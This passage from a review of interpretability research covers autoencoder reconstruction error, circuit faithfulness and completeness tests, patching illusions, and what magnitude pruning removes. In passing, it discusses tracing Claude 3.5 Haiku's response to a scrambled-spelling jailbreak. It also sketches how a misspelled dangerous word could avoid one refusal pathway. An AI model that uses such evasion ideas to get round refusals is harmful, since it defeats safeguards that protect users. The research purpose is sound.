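Ameisen and colleagues met a more extreme case when they tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a jailbreak written in scrambled spelling. Error nodes filled nearly all of the diagram for the scrambled words. Ordinary refusal features were active at the start of the model's reply, so the diagram could show the last step before the refusal, but not how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

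Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which differs from a sparse autoencoder in what it tries to rebuild. It reads the residual stream and predicts what the neurons in each layer will add to it. The error nodes supply whatever it gets wrong, so the diagram always reproduces the model's output exactly, even when its features explain almost nothing. In a smaller model, when the researchers ran their largest transcoder without this correction, its most likely next word matched the original model's on only half of a varied set of prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the model was very confident.)

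A transcoder could match the model perfectly on its training text and still fail on unusual prompts. Many different functions can agree on ordinary text, and the transcoder may have learned one that differs from the model's elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues also think their transcoder has too few features to cover every concept the model represents.

The example shows that the features missed most of the explanation, and it strongly suggests that the missing part was in the error. But the diagrams don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, so some of the recognition could have happened in attention. A useful next test would be to delete the errors on the scrambled words and see whether the model still refuses. If it did, the few features on those words, together with attention, might be enough to produce the refusal.

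### An anomaly detector that needs its error

De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, deleted the autoencoders' error in a system that finds defects in photographs of objects. The detector, PatchCore, divides a photograph into patches and represents each as a vector. It compares each vector with the nearest one from photographs of normal objects and treats a larger difference as a sign of a defect. De Santis and colleagues trained autoencoders on these differences and measured how well the detector worked with only the features or only the error.

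They used a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen defective object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the averages over 40 types of object or scene:

| What the detector used | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error | 0.872 | 0.807 |
| Features only | 0.837 | 0.776 |
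| Error only | 0.870 | not tested |

Without the error, the detector ranked about 16% of pairs wrongly, up from 13%, so the error contained something useful that the features lacked. But most of the information seems to have been in both, since either worked fairly well alone. The error worked better than the features, although nobody would have looked at it to explain the detector.

The result is less surprising because the autoencoders were unusually crude. They had 64 features, could use at most four at a time, and were typically trained on about 20 photographs. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original difference was about 0.5. At that similarity, even a reconstruction of the ideal length leaves about 75% of the original's squared length in the error ($1 - 0.5^2$). The result shows that an error can contain a lot of useful information, but it is weak evidence of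 how much would remain in the error of a far better autoencoder.

De Santis and colleagues kept the error in their main method because a new defect may look nothing like the ones in the training photographs. Deleting the error lowered AUROC by 0.031 on photographs with added noise, blur, or changes in brightness and contrast, slightly less than the 0.036 drop on ordinary ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the error matters more on unfamiliar inputs, because corrupting a photograph isn't the same as showing the detector a new kind of defect.

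The effect also depended on the type of object. In a separate set of three types, deleting the error lowered AUROC by 15% for metal parts but raised it by 10% for circuit boards. For circuit boards, the error apparently contained more distracting than useful information.

### Which features an autoencoder leaves out

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out what the best possible set of features could leave in the error. The theory covers autoencoders that minimise the average of the squared error plus a penalty on feature activations:

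$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalises feature activations more heavily. For a feature that doesn't overlap with any other and has a true activation of $a$, the autoencoder minimises $(a-f)^2 + 2\lambda f$ by setting the recorded activation $f$ to $a-\lambda$, or to zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, it records a true activation of 5 as 4, and one of 0.8 as zero. All of the weak activation goes into the error, even though the autoencoder has the right feature.

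The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a missing feature has an activation of $A$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs. Learning it saves $A^2$ in squared error on those inputs, but costs $\lambda^2$ in remaining error and $2\lambda(A-\lambda)$ in penalty. The average saving is

$$p\left[A^2 - \lambda^2 - 2\lambda(A-\lambda)\right] = p(A-\lambda)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, learning a feature that has an activation of 10 on 1 input in 10,000 lowers the average loss by 0.0081, while learning one that has an activation of 2 on 1 input in 100 lowers it by 0.01. An autoencoder with room for only one more feature would therefore do better to learn the weaker, more common one, and the rare feature would stay in the error even though it is very strong when it occurs.

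Dorrell shows that an autoencoder with no limit on its number of features could reduce its loss by adding a feature whenever the error on any input was longer than $\lambda$. Rare features with large activations would eventually get their own features in the autoencoder. Signals shorter than $\lambda$ might never get one, however many features the autoencoder had.

A missing feature can also distort the features that the autoencoder does learn. Suppose just one feature is missing and it occurs independently of the others. If $\theta$ is the angle between its direction and that of a learned feature, Dorrell's condition for leaving it entirely in the error becomes

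$$-\frac{\lambda}{Ap} \le \cos\theta \le \frac{\lambda}{A(1-p)}$$

If the condition fails, the autoencoder can lower its loss by changing the learned feature to absorb some of the missing one. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature with an activation of 10 on half of all inputs can stay in the error only if the cosine is between −0.2 and 0.2. If it occurs on only 1 input in 1,000, the lower limit disappears and the upper one is about 0.1. If its activation is also only 1, both limits disappear, so it can stay in the error whatever its direction. By this condition, rare and weak features are the easiest to leave out.

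The result is different when one concept is a special case of another. Suppose a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is. According to the theory, except at one exact angle, the learned "dog" feature absorbs part of the labrador direction rather than leaving "labrador" separately in the error. Someone reading the feature's top-activating examples might still call it "dog" and miss the labrador part.

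Dorrell tested the theory on autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small's activations on web text. A related condition on pairs of features held for all 14 million pairs tested on web text, but failed for some pairs on French, German and computer code. The condition on the error also failed on code, so the errors there contained patterns that an autoencoder trained well on code would have captured. The clearest failures involved features that respond to blank space in code but to formatting in web text.

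The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so an autoencoder can meet them and still have poor features. The theory also assumes a penalty on total activation, while many current autoencoders keep the $k$ largest activations or use thresholds. Those rules don't shrink strong activations by $\lambda$, but they still set weak ones to zero.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed a case in which the missing signal isn't weak in total. Passages of reasoning often share a simple cue, such as the word "wait", but otherwise vary widely in their wording and steps. In their simplified model, the cue has one direction to itself, while the variation spreads randomly over many. A penalty like Dorrell's removes any component below some threshold. If $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical size of one component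 of the variation, the share of the variation's squared length that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

Suppose the cue and the variation both have length 1, the variation is spread over 400 directions, and the threshold is 0.2. Each component of the variation is typically about 0.05, so $u = 4$ and the autoencoder keeps less than 0.01% of the variation's squared length. The cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.8. The autoencoder loses almost all of the variation because it consists of many small components. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep the $k$ largest activations.

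Their experiments suggest that real autoencoders do favour simple cues. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated 45–90% of these features, depending on the combination. This doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is in the error. It could also be spread over many features, or may not exist in the form the researchers were looking for.

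If rare concepts stay in the error because they are rare in the training text, making them more common should help the autoencoder learn them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that Claude 3 Sonnet's autoencoders were more likely to have a feature for a concept that appeared often in their training data. Kissane and colleagues describe later work in which adding synthetic text about biological weapons produced more features on that subject and improved classifiers built from the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes a similar approach, with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts.

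Specialising an autoencoder means choosing a subject in advance, and it can increase the error on other subjects. Kissane and colleagues' chat autoencoder had the same number of features as the Pile autoencoder and covered conversations better, but it explained only 74% of the variance on text from the Pile, compared with 81% for the Pile autoencoder.

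## On which inputs do pruned circuits fail?

Besides reconstruction error, circuits leave out attention heads, neurons and connections that researchers can observe directly but judge unimportant. Researchers usually choose which parts to keep by their average effect over many prompts, then ablate the rest of the network and measure how well the circuit does the task alone. Both the selection and the test can miss a part that matters on only a few prompts.

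### Three tests for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. They scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56. They then worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal each attention head sends to later parts of the model with its value on a similar sentence containing three different names, to find the heads that changed the score most. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

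To run the circuit alone, they set all other heads to their average output on sentences with three different names. These averages keep information about the grammar but not about which name the sentence repeats. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the circuit's. The circuit is *faithful* if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, and $F(C)$ was 87% of $F(M)$.

A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains nothing else. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the whole model, and compare the scores. This gap should be small for every $K$:

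$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

For minimality, every part $v$ in the circuit should make a large difference after the removal of some other set $K$:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Wang and colleagues needed a test of completeness because of the *backup heads*. Three "name mover" heads normally copy the correct name to the output, but knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers added the eight most influential of these backups to the circuit. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while one seemed to copy the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because parts of it were randomly switched off during training.

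The circuit also has two *negative heads*, which attend to the correct name and lower its score. Wang and colleagues thought these might help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues later showed that one of them suppresses copying in general.

Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers built up $K$ one head at a time to maximize the gap, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It matched the model's score better than the full circuit did, even though it omitted heads that the model uses, probably because the effects of the omitted helpful and harmful heads cancelled out.

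The circuit did predict a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name the sentence repeats, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John. But some heads behaved differently on these sentences, in a way the circuit didn't account for.

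### The worst cases for three circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. They tested the names circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model made only of attention layers, predicts which parameter comes next in the description of a Python function.

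They ablated each connection outside a circuit by giving it the value it has on another input from the same task, called the *corrupted input*. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, which makes a million pairs. They then measured the *KL divergence* between the model's probabilities for the next token, $M(t)$, and the circuit's, $C(t)$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

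The divergence is zero if the model and the circuit assign identical probabilities. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 1 and the circuit gives it 0.01, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

The earlier work had paired inputs more carefully. In the names task, for example, the corrupted sentence had the same place and object as the original and differed only in the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed the inputs freely, reasoning that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on places or objects. They also repeated the test with another million pairs matched in the original way:

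| Circuit | Mixed pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Matched pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit's most likely answer matches the model's even on its ten worst mixed pairs. These pairs combine a year late in its century, such as 1694, which has few valid answers, with a year ending in 01, for which almost any answer is valid.

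For the other two circuits, free mixing makes even the typical result poor, so the mixed test is not very informative about rare inputs. The matched test is more useful. In it, the names circuit is usually close to the model, but about 1 pair in 1,000 has a divergence above 3.85, and the worst is 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the bad cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model answers "Stephen", while the circuit confidently answers "Jacob".

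### Are dormant parts responsible?

Six of the ten worst mixed pairs for the names circuit involve a kiss or a necklace. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all million pairs by object, the circuit's worst failures were especially bad for these two, though they were also bad for some other objects and places. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be dormant in ordinary contexts and become active when a sentence mentions something romantic, but they didn't look for such parts.

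The corrupted inputs may explain more of the ten worst mixed pairs than romance does. All four kiss pairs use the same sentence, about Erica and Justin. Five of the ten pairs share one corrupted input, in which Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. That sentence naturally ends with "them", which is the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten pairs. The ablated connections seem to carry content from the corrupted sentence into the circuit.

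The same thing seems to happen with docstrings. Seven of the ten worst pairs share a corrupted input whose parameters include "file", and in all seven the circuit answers "file", which isn't in the original input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that parts outside the circuit have a strong role and perhaps activate only on certain inputs. These parts can clearly influence the answer, but here the ablation set their values.

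The sizes of the mixed divergences also look doubtful. In two of the ten worst name pairs, the circuit's top answer is the correct name, yet the reported divergence is above 13. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the top-ranked token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the full model is nearly certain of that same token, the divergence can't be much above $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.8, so the reported divergences and answers can't both describe a single prediction. The divergences may have been added up over several positions in the sentence.

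The matched pairs are better evidence that something is missing from the circuit. Their corrupted sentences mention the same object as the originals, so the ablation doesn't introduce a different one. Of the ten bad cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, eight involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. These are three of the task's eight objects, so we would expect about four such cases by chance. In all ten, the circuit wrongly gives the repeated name. In seven, that name doesn't appear in the corrupted sentence, so it can't have come from there.

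A head outside the circuit could also be equally active on every sentence, rather than dormant on most, but change the answer only when the other heads leave the two names nearly tied. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the heads' activations on sentences that differ only in the object, such as "kiss" and "bone", and then ablate only the heads that become active for "kiss". If the circuit is missing heads that are usually dormant, this ablation should cause errors on sentences about kisses and have almost no effect on the others.

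### Parts that look unnecessary one at a time

The faithfulness test compares two averages, so a circuit's errors on different inputs can cancel, just as a single part's effects can.

Parts can also cancel each other out on a single input. In a forum post about these tests, Niels and Iván imagine a model in which one part does the whole task, another always adds 1 to the output, and another always subtracts 1. Removing either of the last two makes the output wrong, so both look essential, but removing them together leaves the output unchanged. Testing parts one at a time can therefore leave unneeded parts in a circuit.

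They can also discard parts that matter. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which two parts can jointly affect a third. In an AND relation, both parts are needed. In an OR relation, either is enough. In an ADDER relation, each contributes a share. Researchers can test a part by removing it from a working network, or by restoring it in a network that is running on a corrupted input:

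| Relation | Remove one part | Restore one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect disappears | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | The effect returns |
| ADDER | The effect weakens | Some of the effect returns |

Most methods for finding circuits work by removing parts of the network. A program that prunes one connection at a time will delete one side of an OR relation and keep the other, which has now become essential. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete. Faster methods estimate each connection's effect while everything else is intact, so they can score both sides zero and discard both.

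Chen and colleagues use both tests to classify connections. They label a connection AND if only removal detects it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. The two tests need comparable cutoffs, because a mismatch can make an ADDER look like an AND or an OR. In the language models Chen and colleagues studied, OR relations typically joined backup paths for the same function.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. GPT-2 small could still do the names task after they knocked out any single layer of neurons except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the later layers together. Testing each layer separately would have suggested that nearly all of them were unnecessary.

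An OR relation could make a pruned circuit miss behaviour on rare inputs if its two sides respond to different clues. For example, a model might refuse a request if one head detects a dangerous word or another detects harmful intent. Both heads are active on ordinary harmful requests, so a circuit that contains only the first head would score perfectly on them. If someone misspells the dangerous word, only the second head responds, so the model still refuses but the circuit predicts that it will comply.

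For at least one task, the rest of the model doesn't seem to contain a strong alternative to the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. It used a newer test of completeness, in which researchers ablate the circuit and check what the rest of the model can still do. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed almost all of it. A good backup path would have kept the model working. But the study tested only 40 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, which is too few to say much about rare kinds of sentence.

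### Can a test activate a dormant pathway?

An experiment can also make a part look important when the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied *subspace patching*, which replaces only part of an activation. Researchers choose a direction $v$ and change how far the activation extends along it, from its value on the current input, $p_B$, to its value on another input, $p_A$:

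$$\text{patched activation}=\text{original activation}+(p_A-p_B)\,v$$

A tiny network that returns its input unchanged illustrates the problem. An input of $x$ gives three hidden units the activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but would affect the output if it were active.

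Now suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activations change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, so the output becomes $2\times 2+1=5$. The output changes because the two inputs produce different values in the first unit, which the network ignores, and patching along this direction uses that difference to activate the dormant second unit. The result could wrongly suggest that we have found where the network stores its input.

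Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They took a layer of neurons for which Wang and colleagues had found no significant role in the names task, and searched for a direction in it that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching that direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They concluded that most of the effect came from a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

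A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the lead by 140.7%, which put the wrong name ahead on average. The reduction was still 127.5% without the ineffective component.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects to calling this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues show that the check also rejects the third unit in the tiny network, which does carry the signal. Patching that unit's value from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives an output of 5. When they remove the component of that direction that can't affect the output, the same patch gives only 1.8. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch changed the model's answer in 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in some of their own work.

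Makelov and colleagues argued that the change in the lead is a better measure because several parts share the job. One part could account for half of the lead but be unable to change many answers alone. They acknowledged that their result could also be described as a layer containing two signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one, but they thought it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

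Wu and colleagues are right that the check can reject a genuine signal, but the GPT-2 result still shows that a successful patch doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction. Nor does a successful patch show that there is a prompt that could activate the dormant pathway. A researcher can write any value into a layer, while an attacker who controls only the prompt can produce only activations that result from some text.

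### What pruning removes from a single graph

The single-prompt graphs of Ameisen and colleagues avoid averaging but still need pruning. The researchers score each graph for completeness, though not in the sense that Wang and colleagues use. Their score is roughly the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from sources still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned ones. On the acronym prompt mentioned earlier, they compared four thresholds:

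| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing 99 of the 236 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04. Removing the next 82 lowers it by 0.13, and removing another 28 lowers it by 0.12. The default graph, with 55 nodes, is much easier to read than the largest one, but the 181 nodes it leaves out account for 0.17 of completeness. Each of these nodes contributes little on this prompt, though some could contribute much more on another.

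A graph made for one prompt can also lack features that matter on another, even when the model outputs the same word for both. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

The method fails on some prompts even before pruning. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that it answered "B" because of a feature for text following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depends on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Error nodes can also hide the explanation on unusual prompts, such as the one in scrambled spelling.

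### Do researchers find the same circuit twice?

If small changes in the prompts produce a different circuit, what a researcher discards depends partly on chance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced this instability with a better way of scoring connections, but found that the wording of the prompts still affected the circuit. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits found with templates from the same group shared many connections, while circuits from different groups shared almost none.

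Averaging over templates may therefore mix several circuits and leave out connections that matter for only one of them. Since a task has countless possible templates, Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that researchers can find a comprehensive circuit for it.

Researchers' choices also matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted inputs and other settings, using only options from published work.

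At a fixed size, the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* differed less than random circuits would (instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42), so the searches were finding real structure. But agreement about what the circuits did was barely above chance. The study covers one model and one task.

Different circuits can still be equally useful. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built two circuits in Gemma-2-2B for toxic text and two for sycophancy, each from a different random sample of examples. The two circuits shared 77% of their combined connections for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy, but the steering directions derived from them were nearly the same, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy.

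Some apparent failures on single inputs also come from how researchers calculate the score. Wu, Tonin and Cevher point out that a common measure divides the circuit's effect by the model's. If the model's effect is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.75, the relative error is about 6%. If the effects are 0.01 and −0.04, the absolute error is still 0.05, but the relative error is 500%. This doesn't explain the worst matched pairs for the names circuit, because KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect and the circuit confidently gave the wrong name.

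Ideally, a circuit would come with a guarantee for untested inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as robust if its output stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a set of examples. A new template or an unusual request could lie far outside that region, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether rare tokens have circuits of their own. They had five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, grouped the tokens by frequency, and searched for circuits separately in each group, finding 75 in all. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core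 shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The differences therefore seem to come mostly from the search, which has to choose among connections that can replace one another. Makou and colleagues also found that a common, more lenient test can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This test keeps every outgoing connection from any part that has at least one connection in the circuit, including many that the explanation leaves out.

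This result is good evidence against assuming that rare inputs need a separate mechanism. But copying is less likely than many tasks to need one, because the model can use the same procedure for every token. The test could also miss differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, so it wouldn't detect a mechanism that changes the answer on 1 input in 1,000.

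## Do rare inputs depend on a network's small weights?

A weight is the number by which a connection multiplies the signal passing through it. In *magnitude pruning*, researchers rank a network's weights by absolute value and set the smallest to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run the network and sometimes to remove hidden triggers. Unlike pruning a circuit, which leaves the network intact, pruning weights produces a second network. Researchers can run both networks on the same inputs and see exactly where their answers differ.

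Average accuracy can hide most of these differences. Suppose that on 10,000 inputs, pruning turns 300 right answers into wrong ones and 290 wrong answers into right ones. That changes 590 answers but lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A large loss of accuracy in a rare category would also barely lower the average.

### Where pruned image classifiers change their answers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, removing small weights gradually during training. For each test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks with the most common answer among 30 unpruned ones. They also tested which of the 1,000 categories gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average:

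| Weights removed | Images with a different answer | Categories affected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.7% |
| 30% | 1,819 | 68 | 76.5% |
| 50% | 2,193 | 170 | 75.9% |
| 70% | 3,073 | 372 | 75.0% |
| 90% | 5,136 | 637 | 72.6% |
| None, but weights rounded to 16 bits | 2,019 | 58 | 76.7% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 4 points, or roughly 2,000 of the 50,000 test images, but it changed the most common answer on 5,136 images. The average loss in the categories that did worse was much larger than the average gain in those that did better.

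The results at 30% are much less striking. With 1,000 categories and a 5% significance threshold, we would expect chance alone to make about 50 look affected. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which barely changes a network, produced more disagreements than removing 30% of the weights. Many of these disagreements are probably over close calls. If 16 unpruned networks answer "paddle" and 14 answer "canoe", almost any change could reverse the majority.

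The images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were often ambiguous, which isn't the same as being rare. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which ones the networks disagreed on. People judged that 44% of the disagreement images required a choice between very similar categories, compared with 9% of the others. They found several objects in 59% of the disagreement images, compared with 40% of the others, and a wrong or inadequate label in 20%, compared with 9%. Unpruned networks also did badly on the images whose classification changed at 90% pruning, classifying only about 40% correctly.

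Tests on corrupted photographs avoid this selection problem, because the researchers didn't choose the images by looking for disagreements. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.1% on photographs with altered brightness, but from 42.2% to 25.3% on those with impulse noise (random specks). The relative loss was 40% with impulse noise and 5% on ordinary photographs, so pruning did much more harm on some unfamiliar inputs than one would expect from the usual test.

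This still doesn't show that the missing ability was stored in the small weights of the original networks. The pruned networks started from random weights and adapted to pruning as they trained. They may have done worse on noisy photographs because they had less capacity, regardless of which weights were removed.

### Do under-represented groups lose more?

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the errors of each kind changed by different amounts:

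| Error | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Calling someone blond who isn't | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Missing someone who is blond | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the error rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and connect this to the shortage of blond men in the training data. But the men in that row are not blond, and the data included plenty of them. For blond men, the rare group, the rate at which the networks missed them rose by 5 percentage points, compared with 8 for blond women. The networks already missed most blond men, so that rate had less room to rise. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

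Age made a clearer difference, with total errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. Pruning affected groups unequally, but not simply in proportion to how rare they were.

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025), a later study of text classifiers, also separates difficulty from rarity. It compared pruned and unpruned versions of BERT and an older kind of language network, using eight pruning methods and four datasets. Accuracy fell much more on texts where the two versions disagreed, partly because these texts were chosen for having changed answers. In the two datasets with many categories, disagreements were spread across categories roughly in proportion to their size, except in the most common ones. In earlier work on medical images, which the paper cites, Holste and colleagues (2023) found that pruning did harm rare categories more.

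The disagreement texts were only a few per cent longer and harder to read. The study confirms that pruning affects some inputs more than others, but gives little support to the idea that rare categories are especially vulnerable. It didn't include models that generate text.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, tested small weights more directly by removing them from pretrained language models. They proposed that these weights contain knowledge a model needs for difficult tasks. To vary a task's difficulty, they changed the number of answer options, the number of worked examples in the prompt, or the amount of text the model had to search for an answer. They also compared different tasks, ranking them by how far the model fell short of people.

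In all of these tests, removing small weights did more harm on harder tasks. The chat model Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% of its weights without doing worse on a broad set of exam questions when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none. On some difficult tasks, removing 10–20% of the weights caused a significant drop in performance.

Some of the pattern may come from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. It scores 70% with two options and 55% with four. If pruning destroys all its knowledge, the scores fall to 50% and 25%, relative losses of 29% and 55%. The model has lost the same knowledge in both cases, but the four-option test makes the loss look nearly twice as large. Yin and colleagues measured relative losses, so their comparison of two, three and four options has this problem.

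Results from a larger model suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) includes scores for Llama 2 70B on two four-option multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag's questions are about what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation, and MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Small weights removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 69.7% |
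| 50% | 83.5% | 62.2% |
| 65% | 70.6% | 31.5% |

After losing 65% of its weights, the model was only a little better than guessing on MMLU but still did fairly well on HellaSwag. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) also found that pruned reasoning models collapse sooner on harder tests.

Researchers disagree about which abilities pruning damages first. In *UniComp* (2026), a pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse, with reasoning declining gradually and factual recall abruptly. The disagreement may come partly from the kinds of test used. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* were multiple-choice, so a model could keep part of its score by guessing, and recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Until researchers settle this, the claim that pruning harms performance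 more on difficult tasks is better supported than any claim about what kind of knowledge small weights contain.

Difficult tasks might also suffer more from any kind of damage. To check this, Yin and colleagues compared pruning with *quantization*, which stores every weight less precisely instead of removing some. The harm from quantization rose less consistently with difficulty. This suggests the pattern isn't common to all forms of compression, though the two methods may have done different amounts of damage overall.

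Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they either removed its small weights or kept them. The models that kept them did better, even when the researchers froze those weights during fine-tuning or let the removed weights grow back in the other models. The original values therefore contained something useful that fine-tuning didn't easily restore. But in some of these tests the "small" weights were 70–90% of the network, so this is weak evidence about the very smallest ones.

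### When removing small components helps

Small parts of a network can also do harm. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, broke a weight matrix $W$ into components with a singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component reads the signal along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. Researchers kept the components with the largest singular values and removed the rest, often more than 90% of all components, without retraining.

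Doing this to a single matrix in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. The effect varied by model and question set. Llama 2 7B improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on the same questions, and GPT-J's accuracy on a different set fell from 19.6% to 19.5%.

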